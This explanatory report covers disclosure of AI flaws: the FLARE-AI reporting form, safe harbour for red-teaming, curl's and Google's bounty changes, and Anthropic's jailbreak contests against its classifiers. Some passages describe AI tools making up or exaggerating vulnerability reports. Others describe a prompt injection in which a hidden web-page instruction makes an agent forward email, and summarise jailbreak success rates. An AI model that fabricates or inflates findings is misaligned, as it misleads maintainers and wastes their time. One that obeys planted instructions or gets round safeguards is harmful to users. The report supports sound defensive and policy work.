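| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A long form may put reporters off, but a short one can leave out information the recipient needs. For example, recipients told the researchers that they set priorities partly by whether a flaw is already public or soon will be. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about this.

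Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had previously found. People who wrote reports wanted a simple form, while those who received them wanted more information. The team required only a few fields and made the rest optional.

The researcher whose AI agent forwarded an email because of an instruction hidden in a web page could report the flaw on FLARE-AI. She would first answer three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Her answers would be no, yes and no, so she would be writing a vulnerability report. If an attacker had already stolen somebody's email this way, she would be reporting a security incident. Harm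 without an attacker counts as a real-world incident, and a flaw with neither harm nor an attacker is a *hazard*, the term safety engineers use for conditions that could lead to harm. She would then see only the fields for her type of report.

The six required fields are an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Reporters can also add contact details, steps to reproduce the failure, how often it occurs, the policy it seems to break, supporting files, their plans for publication, and a session identifier, which lets the developer find the conversation in its logs. Developers particularly wanted to know whether a reporter had used a model through the developer's website, through an API, or inside another company's product.

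The person filing the report estimates the severity for individuals and for society separately. Academic researchers had asked for separate estimates because a failure such as flattery can be trivial for one user and serious across many millions. If she does not know which model her agent uses, she can choose "unknown".

FLARE-AI turns her answers into a file that other programs can read. One version uses JSON, a common format for structured data, and another adds links between items, such as from a model to its developer. The team designed the files to work with existing systems, including the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and CERT/CC's database, so nobody has to retype the report.

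The software then suggests recipients based on her answers. For this flaw, they would probably include the agent's developer and CERT/CC. She can choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases and send the report to all her chosen recipients at once, or download the file without sending it. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default and does not publish reports itself.

This would have saved Spira and colleagues some work when they wrote to several companies about planted instructions. It might not have got them better answers, because a company can still apply its own rules and decline a report it receives through FLARE-AI.

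### Safe harbour

People who test a model without an invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking and similar tests. They knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised, costing the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. They also reported that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Their evidence came from people who had gone ahead with their research, so it is weak evidence of how many others the rules had deterred.

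They proposed two kinds of protection. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. Their model wording waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. It also covers two American laws under which companies might sue: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which concerns unauthorised access to computers, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which concerns bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company tries not to penalise researchers' accounts and restores any that it suspends by mistake.

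In return, the researchers agree not to damage systems or harm users. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. They also keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This restricts them much less than Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement, which still applies after the company has fixed a jailbreak.

A company might worry that attackers would call themselves researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reply that legal safe harbour would depend on a person's conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, and that someone who used a model's answers to hurt people would have no protection. This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions, because a company that sees a user extracting instructions for growing a pathogen has to decide at once whether to stop them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty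 and suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance, or that an independent body could review suspensions.

Advance approval is a kind of vetting, so on the most dangerous subjects the two sides disagree less about whether to vet people than about who should do it. The proposal supports vetting by outside bodies because company programmes can favour insiders. It reports a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants to get access.

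Companies have promised more since then, though not always clearly. In early 2024 their promises mostly covered conventional security research, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI read a draft of the proposal and extended its promise to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protections.

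In January, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement to accompany its older one for security research. Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems, but it does not bind others. OpenAI says on its security page that it values "hackers acting in good faith". That invitation to report flaws is welcome, but it is weaker than an explicit promise not to sue.

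A company can give up its own right to sue, but its promise, however well worded, cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing criminal charges. The promise could still help the researcher's defence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which depends on whether access was authorised. It would help much less with an offence that does not depend on the company's permission. Other people could also sue, and the model wording then commits the company only to making it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

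The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne meant its new statement to build on this policy. But the department defined this research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", so the policy less clearly protects someone testing a model for racial bias or dangerous advice. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that their company has urged the department to cover AI research too. The department can also change its own policy, so Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues think reliable protection from prosecution may require legislation.

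### Reports involving illegal material

Researchers face the greatest legal danger when a model produces child sexual abuse material. Possessing such an image, even a synthetic one, may be a crime, and good intentions may be no defence. Screenshots are ordinary evidence in most reports, but here a researcher might commit one offence by keeping the screenshot and another by sending it to the company. Of the twelve systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database's form had guidance on this, although Google directs people to a separate page for illegal content.

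FLARE-AI raises the matter in its opening questions so that people know the risk before they upload anything. Anyone who answers yes leaves the standard process and is directed to the proper authorities. The warning also appears if someone later classifies the impact as sexualisation, harm to children or a violation of human rights. Child-safety experts had pointed out that different people might file the same failure under any of these.

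The experts recommended two reports. The reporter would send the evidence to an organisation such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The reporter would also send FLARE-AI a report that identified only the model and the type of problem, with no images or prompts. Some experts wanted to remove the free-text fields too, in case a detailed description was itself illegal.

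Longpre and colleagues write in some places that FLARE-AI blocks these reports entirely and in another that it restricts what they may contain. The difference matters because the developer is the one who can fix the model. Under a complete block, the developer may hear nothing until one of the authorities contacts it. A short notice naming the model and the type of problem would let the developer start investigating, probably at little risk to the reporter.

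### Costs and risks

If a programme accepts every kind of flaw, recipients have to sort through reports that a narrow scope would have excluded. Longpre and colleagues accept this extra work because fewer real flaws would go unreported, and they argue that the opening questions and structured fields make reports quicker to sort. These should help with honest reports that lack important details, but they do little about false ones, because a language model can fill in the extra fields too.

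The session identifier is more promising. A developer could use it to find the conversation in its logs and check whether the failure happened, which would take far less time than reproducing it. But the field is optional, and other companies that receive the same report cannot see those logs.

Sending reports to many recipients also multiplies the time wasted on bad ones. If ten organisations each spend half an hour on a false report, they lose five hours between them. The centre that Longpre and Appel describe would reduce this waste by sorting reports before forwarding them, whereas FLARE-AI forwards them without anyone checking them first. Security researchers also warned the FLARE-AI team that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software that would recognise reports with similar meanings. The team's list of major design changes does not include such software.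 A reporter could avoid some of the duplicated work by sending a report only to CERT/CC, which already coordinates between vendors, but CERT/CC would then have to do the work itself.

Sharing also lets more people learn about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Longpre and colleagues admit that a central collection of flaws would attract attackers, but say that FLARE-AI stores no reports centrally and lets the reporter decide who receives them. They also plan to give developers the full technical details and public databases only the information that is safe to publish. These are sensible precautions, but every recipient still gets a copy, some by email, and an attacker needs to breach only one recipient. The technical appendix also describes ways for organisations to search for reports and export them in bulk, which seems to require someone to store them.

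When a flaw affects a single product, there is little reason to risk sharing the report more widely before the vendor has fixed it. When several companies have the same flaw, keeping the report from most of them leaves their users exposed to anyone who discovers it independently. A reporter could reasonably send full details to the affected developers at once and give everyone else a brief notice, or nothing, until the agreed period ended. But the reporter would need to know which developers were affected, and most individuals cannot afford to test an attack on a dozen models.

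Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of useful reports, helps companies deal with them faster or improves coordination. Longpre and colleagues leave these questions to future research, but argue that the expected benefits outweigh the risks if the safeguards are adequate. Early sessions with security researchers revealed confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected, but the participants already knew how to find and describe flaws. Most of the organisations consulted were in North America or Europe.

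A fair test would compare reports sent through FLARE-AI with those the same companies receive through their own forms. It should count the valid reports and the hours reviewers spend on invalid ones. It should also record how often a company fixes a flaw first found in a competitor's model, because that is the main benefit that separate company forms cannot provide.

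## The case for keeping the channel and ending the payments

Some open-source software maintainers think organisations should accept reports from anyone but pay for none. They argue that rewards attract people who send worthless reports, and that careful researchers will report serious flaws without being paid. Their evidence comes from AI-assisted reports of flaws in ordinary software. It applies only partly to failures of AI models, because those are harder to reproduce.

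The fullest record comes from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. He has published figures on curl's security reports for years, including some that fit poorly with his own explanations.

### Why a reward might attract bad reports

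Stenberg writes in *Tag Archives*, a page that collects his posts about HackerOne, that the bounty always drew some "luck seekers". These people searched the source code for suspicious patterns and reported what they found without checking it. They did little harm at first because the team could recognise their reports at a glance.

Language models made such reports look careful. On 28 December 2023, a HackerOne user with a decent reputation reported a buffer overflow, a common kind of memory error. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes and could not find the overflow. He asked the reporter where it was, got a series of invented answers and closed the report that afternoon.

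Rough arithmetic shows why a reward could encourage people to send reports that are probably wrong. Curl's bounty paid an average of about $1,150 for each confirmed vulnerability. If somebody can generate a report in five minutes and it has a one in a hundred chance of being right, it is worth about $11 to them on average. That is decent pay for five minutes, and the sender loses almost nothing if the report is wrong. For every correct report, the project might spend an hour or more on each of 99 wrong ones. Ending the bounty reduces the sender's expected earnings to zero, but it doesn't remove every motive, because a security researcher can still boast of having found a flaw in curl.

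### Seven years of paid reports

Curl opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. The project first paid rewards from donations it had received, and the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that raises money from large companies, later took over the payments. In early 2022 Stenberg counted 129 reports over the previous two years, of which 17 (13%) described real vulnerabilities. By about the start of 2024 the total had reached 415 reports, of which 64 (15%) described vulnerabilities and another 77 were mostly ordinary bugs.

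Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the curl team was receiving three or four reports a week in September 2025. Seven experienced maintainers handled them, and assessing one report could take several of them hours or days. Few reports now justified that effort, as the share that were valid had fallen from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

Curl stopped paying bounties on 31 January 2026. By then the programme had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000, and Stenberg was proud of the result. He gave three reasons for ending it. The team was receiving many "AI slop" reports, which a language model had largely made up. Other reports had become worse, probably because AI tools had misled the people who wrote them. Many reporters argued hard that their finding was critical but rarely helped to fix anything. Stenberg expected the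 best reporters to keep writing in without a reward, and he preferred ending the bounty to charging people a fee to submit reports.

### Better reports, and far more of them

On the same day, curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code, partly to make the end of the bounty obvious. The move was a mistake, because GitHub sent the full text of each confidential report by email, had no place for the team to discuss a report out of the reporter's sight, and offered no way to publish rejected reports. On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

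Reports fell sharply in February. Stenberg thought ending the bounty had helped, but he also wondered whether people had not yet found the new address, and whether returning to HackerOne would bring the bad reports back.

The volume of reports returned without the slop. In *High-Quality Chaos*, published on 22 April, Stenberg (2026) wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities. A larger share than before also identified ordinary bugs. Weekly numbers were small. Stenberg's weekly letter of 11 April 2026 mentions seven new reports, one of which the team confirmed.

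By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. The work had not become lighter even though the validity rate had tripled. In 2025 the team received three or four reports a week, of which fewer than 5% were valid, so it rejected a little over three a week. At seven reports a week and a validity rate of 15%, it would reject about six. Roughly half of the rejected reports would describe ordinary bugs that were still worth fixing, which adds work. Better reports also take longer to assess, as Stenberg (2026) said in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, and several people running the same tools often send the same finding.

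Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* on 7 October that curl would publish its next release a few weeks early because of one serious unpaid report. The flaw was only the third that curl had rated high since 2021. The same release fixed 21 lesser vulnerabilities, compared with about 13 vulnerabilities a year that curl had confirmed while it paid bounties.

### Minor flaws in public

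Later that month curl received about ten new reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. The team therefore decided to stop handling minor vulnerabilities in private. Since 26 October people have had to report any flaw they consider low or medium in severity as a public GitHub issue. Only flaws rated high or critical stay confidential on HackerOne.

Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that handling minor flaws publicly will let more people share the work, though he doesn't expect each report to take less of it. Researchers with AI tools already examine every security fix that curl publishes, looking for related mistakes. If they can see the fix while the team is writing it, they may catch those mistakes before the release. Attackers can see the flaw too, but Stenberg accepts this for flaws that would do limited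 damage. He isn't much worried that somebody will publish a severe flaw by mistake, because reporters almost never understate what they have found.

A curl maintainer marks each new public report for assessment, and anyone may comment. If the team decides that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability, Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), they treat it as an ordinary bug but will reconsider if somebody makes a convincing objection. Curl can't simply ignore low-severity flaws, because if it refuses to list a real one in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and another body may list it.

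An AI company would gain less from this arrangement, because outsiders can write a fix for curl but cannot retrain the company's model. They could still help decide whether a reported failure is real and how much it matters. Publishing reports of minor failures, such as a chatbot inventing a book title, would carry little risk.

### The 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner

In late October, a curl maintainer signed the project up for a free Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, rating one medium and the rest low. It separately listed 23 ordinary bugs.

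Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team classed five of the 45 as low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. That one had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) were worth fixing, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. That vulnerability rate is below curl's average for 2026, partly because the project had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Another 80% were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of reports earlier in the year. No user had ever run into most of these bugs.

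Curl offered no reward for the scanner's findings, yet the scanner labelled 40 issues as vulnerabilities that the maintainers did not. Stenberg had complained in January about people who exaggerated their findings, and he suspected that the bounty encouraged bad reports, but some of the exaggeration evidently comes from the tools. In his October post *ignore the slop*, he wrote that AI was still poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability, and that human reporters were too.

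Eleven of the bugs remained unfixed on 18 November. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 5 December 2026 that the team had received 25 more findings from the scanner, all of low severity, and had put them aside until after its next release. The team already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce with that release. Curl had asked for these scans and could leave the scheme, but it could not opt out of reports from the public. Stenberg was considering leaving the scheme if the findings stayed so trivial.

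### Did ending the payments improve the reports?

Curl's record seems to support Stenberg's original argument, though several things changed at about the time the payments ended. The reports became terrible while curl was paying for them, and within three months of its stopping they were better than they had been for years.

| Period | Paid | Where people reported | Volume | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
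| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 3–4 a week in September | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Much lower | Not published |
| March–April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| November 2026, Anthropic's scanner only | No | Email, then public issues | 45 at once | 11% |

curl's experience before 2025 is evidence against the theory that money causes bad reports, because the project was already paying bounties then and more than 15% of reports were valid. The bounty can at most have made the problem worse after language models made bad reports easy to write.

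Other open-source projects paid for reports without seeing the same increase. HackerOne gave curl figures for the year before its bounty ended, which showed that curl's report volume had risen sharply while that of projects such as Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg published this comparison in the same post in which he suggested that money was a big part of the explanation, and he said he didn't know why curl suffered more than the others. Perhaps its fame made it an obvious target, or perhaps its code, written in a language prone to memory errors, gave the models more chances to report false bugs. HackerOne has a commercial interest in showing that bounties are not to blame. Its figures also don't separate valid reports from invalid ones, so the quality of Ruby's reports could have fallen sharply even if their number stayed the same.

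The models also improved while curl was changing its rules. When asked on social media why report quality had jumped in March, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". An informal poll he ran in April supports him. People from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and Ruby, told him that they were seeing the same trend. It is very unlikely that all of these projects had been paying for reports and stopped when curl did. Ruby was one of the paying projects in HackerOne's comparison, and if it was still paying in April, its reports improved even though it had not ended payments.

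The best evidence in favour of ending the bounty is that the slop did not return in March. The people who had sent it could use HackerOne again, and the only difference was that they could no longer earn a reward. Some may well have given up for that reason, but others may have carried on with better tools and begun to send good reports. HackerOne could check whether the accounts that sent false reports in 2025 stopped reporting or improved.

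Ending the bounty did not stop people from reporting real flaws, including a severe one. Curl expected to publish thirty vulnerabilities before the middle of 2026, which would have cost about $35,000 in rewards at the old average. The savings went mainly to the fund that paid the rewards. Reports fell for only a few weeks in February, which may have been due to the end of payment, the move to GitHub or both. The quality of reports improved, but there is little reason to credit the decision for that. The decision also did not reduce the team's workload for long, although keeping the bounty might have brought in even more reports from people with good tools.

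Curl hasn't gone back to paying, and its current policy is never to offer rewards. Reporters may use HackerOne or, for lesser flaws, GitHub. If the team rejects a report, it explains why.

### Google's pause

Google responded to a similar flood of submissions by closing part of a channel. Since 2022, its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program has paid for reports of flaws in the company's open-source software, such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. Google wrote on the programme's rules page that "as of October 1, 2026, we are no longer accepting product vulnerabilities" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Product vulnerabilities are flaws in the software itself, such as a memory error in code that reads a file. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are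 not valid".

Google closed less of its open-source bounty programme than some headlines suggested. The programme still pays for supply-chain reports, which concern how the software is built and distributed. *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) gives the example of an exposed password that would let an attacker publish a false version. Google will also finish handling any report it received before October. According to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026), it may accept flaws in certain Google Cloud code through its Cloud bounty, and it directs flaws closely linked to its AI products to its AI bounty. People who find other flaws may try another Google bounty or the Patch Rewards Program, which pays $100 to $15,000 for a fix that has stayed in the software for a month. Google calls the pause temporary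 but has promised only an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Google had already tried milder measures. It sorts its open-source projects into four tiers by how sensitive and critical they are. In March it began to demand stronger proof of memory errors in the top two tiers. In April it stopped offering money or public credit for product vulnerabilities in the lower two. This went further than curl, which still credits people who find real flaws. Six months later Google closed the channel for all four tiers. It has not published the number of reports for each tier, so outsiders can't tell whether unpaid reports on the lower two kept arriving in large numbers. If they did, that would be strong evidence that ending payments doesn't solve the problem.

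Google and curl may be describing much the same kinds of report, even though Google paid for at least some product vulnerabilities and received mostly invalid reports in 2026, while curl paid nothing and received good ones. In *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, Keverenge (2026) explains that the reports Google complained about in March were of two kinds. Some included invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding errors that had little effect on security, for example because the program could never reach the faulty code. Curl would call the second kind ordinary bugs and count them as a sign of quality. By a strict standard, about 85% of curl's reports in April were not valid either. Google gave no figures showing how many of its reports included invented explanations.

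The choice between the two responses matters most to someone who has found a real flaw. With curl, they lose the reward but can still send the report. With Google, they can still earn money if they write a fix or show that the flaw affects another product. If they can do neither, they lose the reporting route Google designed for them, and the company may not hear about the flaw until an attacker uses it.

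### The argument for continuing to pay

HackerOne, Bugcrowd and other companies that run bounties say that payment attracts skilled people who would otherwise work on something else. They profit from bounties, so their word alone should not count for much. But Stenberg also wrote that curl's bounty had attracted skilled researchers and directly improved the software.

His explanation of why it worked also suggests when it might stop working. Finding a flaw used to take a person many hours of reading and testing, and the reward compensated them for that time. AI tools now do much of the searching and can often produce a working demonstration after a prompt or two. A project has less reason to pay an outsider for a flaw it could find by running the same tool itself. One of Google's own AI agents, for example, has found more than 500 vulnerabilities of a single type in the company's web applications.

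Google still pays for flaws that the tools cannot find. In May 2026 it raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and cut its payments for flaws in the Chrome browser. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) describes this as a shift towards serious flaws that AI tools are less likely to find. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, it paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, or about $24,000 each on average. People who earn that much from careful work might well do less of it unpaid. OpenAI seems to agree, since it raised its security rewards in November 2026.

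None of this proves that the companies would have received worse reports without paying. A company knows which flaws it paid for, but not which of them someone would have reported without payment. Curl's severe flaw of October is one counterexample. Its finder may have wanted the credit or had an employer who was already paying for the work.

### Paying for failures of AI models

Curl is an unusually easy target for unpaid research. Anyone can download the code, examine it on their own computer and test a suspected flaw as often as they like. Someone who tests a commercial AI model usually has to pay for access and may lose their account. A search for a universal jailbreak can also take a very long time, as it did in Anthropic's early trial. Few people are likely to do this work for free, so curl's experience is a poor reason to abolish rewards for finding universal jailbreaks.

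Users run into many other model failures while doing something else. Someone whose agent has deleted the wrong files doesn't need a reward for noticing, just a reporting form that is easy to find and quick to fill in. The case for an unpaid channel is much stronger for these failures, although a user with no technical training is less likely than a curl reporter to be able to demonstrate them.

The DEF CON contest gives more direct evidence than curl about the effect of payments, because it concerned failures of a model and the organisers changed the payments while the model stayed the same. Participants mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each. Unlike the slop that curl received, these were mostly genuine, but they were too trivial to be worth the reviewers' time. However, the same payments probably kept one participant from giving up before he did much better work.

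A small, predictable reward for something a tool can produce in bulk is the riskiest kind to offer. OpenAI's public safety bounty is less exposed to this risk than the DEF CON contest was, because it pays only for reliable failures that could plausibly cause harm. But as models get better at attacking other models, more people will be able to meet those conditions by running a program overnight.

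## How to budget a continuous search for failures

A company can run programs that attack its own models, hire testers, hold a week-long contest or keep a bounty open all year. It should spend each additional dollar where it is likely to uncover the most serious failures that the company doesn't yet know about. The best use of the money changes over time, because every method finds the easy failures early and because finding more failures helps little if the company can't fix the ones it has already found.

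### What the money pays for

Rewards are the most visible cost, but a search also needs access to the model, staff to triage the reports, engineers to repair the flaws, and testing to check that the repairs work.

Anthropic's early trial of its Constitutional Classifiers gives an idea of how these costs add up. Anthropic paid participants $95,000, and also had to choose them from 800 applicants and assess 113 reports. If each application took fifteen minutes to read and each report took a specialist four hours to assess, this work would have taken about 650 hours and cost about $65,000 at $100 an hour, not including repairs.

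Access costs money too. In a later test, participants made about 695,000 attempts against one version of the classifiers, which would have cost about $35,000 to run at an assumed five cents each. Anthropic at first gave participants credits for its models, then switched to a special version that used no credits, partly to stop people from misusing its platform. Its count of attempts excluded users whom the classifiers rarely blocked, because some of them might have joined for reasons other than testing.

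Repair costs vary widely. In the early trial, one apparent universal jailbreak was due to a programming error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. Engineers can correct an error like that directly. If the classifier itself fails to recognise an attack, they may have to train a new one and then check that it doesn't block ordinary users. The prototype in the trial would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's public chat site, too much for any product. A better version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals, but it raised the computing cost of running the model by almost 24%, an expense that continues for as long as the safeguard runs.

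A programme can therefore be expensive even when it pays out little in rewards. Google rewarded 62 of the 192 reports it received about its open-source software in 2025, according to heise online's *Google*, but the other 130 also needed review.

### Anthropic's contests

Anthropic has published more about the results of its contests than most companies publish about their bounties. In the early trial it offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the model answered. It invited 405 people, and the 183 who took an active part spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

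None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine got answers to more than six. More than 30 succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so the choice of questions strongly affected the result.

Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. On the third day it began offering money: $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000, more than it had promised.

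The main figures for the demonstration cover only the 339 people who passed at least one level, and they spent about 3,700 hours on it. In total, 13,960 people tried it, for more than 10,000 hours. The smaller group's hours are a better measure of skilled effort, but the company had to run the model for everyone.

The public found a universal jailbreak in fewer skilled hours than the invited participants had spent without finding one. But the public contest used different questions, and its classifiers were probably less strict than the prototype. An automated grader also told people at once whether an answer had passed, while participants in the earlier trial usually had one retry after feedback. The result is therefore not good evidence that open contests work better.

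In January 2026 Anthropic published tests of four later versions. It called a jailbreak high-risk if the jailbreak produced answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the contest.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
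|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail | 27.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5 |

The series illustrates why repair and retesting need their own budget. Testers found two kinds of attack that the older design handled badly. Engineers replaced part of it with a classifier that assessed questions and answers together, and the rate of high-risk jailbreaks per attempt fell by about half. But the new classifier cost 50% more to run, so the engineers redesigned the system twice more to make it cheaper. Each redesign could have introduced new weaknesses, so each needed another contest.

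Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to develop. This is encouraging, but one success is too few to estimate the true rate reliably. If the production system had been as weak as the two-stage system before it, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even the older design would have done as well about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions during the series, and began giving participants practice questions with marking guides, which improved their reports. A company that wants to know whether a repair worked should try to keep these conditions the same, and should expect to pay for many more attempts as successes become rare.

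### What Google and Microsoft pay

Google's bug bounties give some idea of how a large company divides its rewards. The company paid $17.1 million in 2025, including a little over $890,000, or about 5%, for flaws in AI systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. In 2024 it received about 150 reports of AI bugs and paid $55,000 in rewards for such bugs, according to MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024*. Its AI rewards rose about sixteenfold in a year but are still much smaller than its rewards for Chrome, cloud services or Android.

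Google seems to have paid almost half of its AI rewards at one event. In April 2025 it invited researchers to Tokyo to attack its AI products, received more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000, or about $5,700 per report. At a similar event for its cloud products, it paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 per report. Over the whole year Google processed 1,774 cloud reports and paid about $3.5 million. If those totals include the event, it paid an average of about $1,150 for each of the remaining reports.

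If Google's rewards reflect the value of a flaw, reports from the cloud event were thus worth about ten times as much to it as the others. Reviewers also had far fewer of them to read. Part of the difference is that Google invites people who have already shown they are good at finding flaws. Events may also pay bonuses, and the rewards don't include travel and staff costs. Still, a timed event for known experts looks like a good use of money when reviewers are short of time.

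Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports between July 2025 and June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). That is about $7,900 per report. Part of the increase over the previous year's $17 million came from a policy that pays for serious flaws outside the listed programmes. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that the policy brought in more than 300 additional reports for more than $800,000. These cost roughly $2,700 each, less than the average, which suggests that widening a programme's scope need not be ruinously expensive. The wider scope was also valuable because it brought in flaws that researchers previously had less reason to report.

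eSecurity Planet gives no separate figure for AI at Microsoft. Anthropic's 2026 paper gives neither the total it paid in rewards nor what it spent on staff. The totals for Google and Microsoft also cover only rewards, so outsiders can't use them to work out what either company spends to find and repair a flaw.

### Automated search and paid outsiders

Developers also use language models to attack their own systems, which is called automated red teaming. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts by combining known techniques and tested them on a model with and without an improved version of its classifiers. About 86% worked without the classifiers, and 4.4% worked with them. No single technique got the model to answer every question. But within a week of the public demonstration opening, someone had found a universal jailbreak for what seems to have been a similar system.

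Automated tests of this kind mostly measure resistance to known attacks. They are still very useful because engineers can rerun them after every change, while a contest takes weeks to organise. Anthropic warns that a company relying only on such tests may fit its safeguards too closely to a limited set of cases, and recommends regular testing by people as well.

The best results may come from people who use automated tools. Nobody in the bounty for Anthropic's two-stage system found a universal jailbreak at full detail, but expert testers outside the bounty did. They needed automated tools and substantial effort, and Anthropic doesn't say how much that effort cost. If a developer has run a contest without finding a serious flaw, this is a reason to spend further money on a few specialists with good tools and plenty of time instead of running the same contest again.

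Another advantage of hired testers is that they are paid whether or not they succeed, so a company can ask them to examine an unpromising part of the system and write down what they tried. Bounty participants choose their own targets and may not report attacks that failed. But a company can hire only people it has heard of, and can direct them only towards failures it can imagine. An open bounty is better for finding users who have stumbled on something that no specialist would have tested.

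Automated search is already very productive for ordinary software. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects in a few months. Testing an AI agent is harder to automate because a program must decide whether the agent has done something harmful, but developers should expect the cost of searching to fall here too. The money saved will often do more good in triage and repair than in further searching.

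### What a prize is worth to the person searching

Suppose a researcher expects to spend 200 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, with a 10% chance of success. Anthropic's top prize of $35,000 would give an expected payment of $3,500, or $17.50 an hour. OpenAI's top prize of $50,000 would raise this to $25 an hour.

Few security professionals would accept either rate from an employer, and here they also have a 90% chance of earning nothing for five weeks' work. At the same odds, the prize would have to be $200,000 to offer an expected $100 an hour. Some people take part anyway because they enjoy it, want the reputation or think their chances are better than 10%. A company gets their work cheaply, but it can't assume that enough of them will take part.

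These numbers are close to those from Anthropic's trial. The $95,000 works out at about $20 per estimated hour, or between $13 and $29 across the confidence interval. In the public demonstration, the rate was about $15 an hour for people who passed at least one level and no more than $5.50 for everyone who tried.

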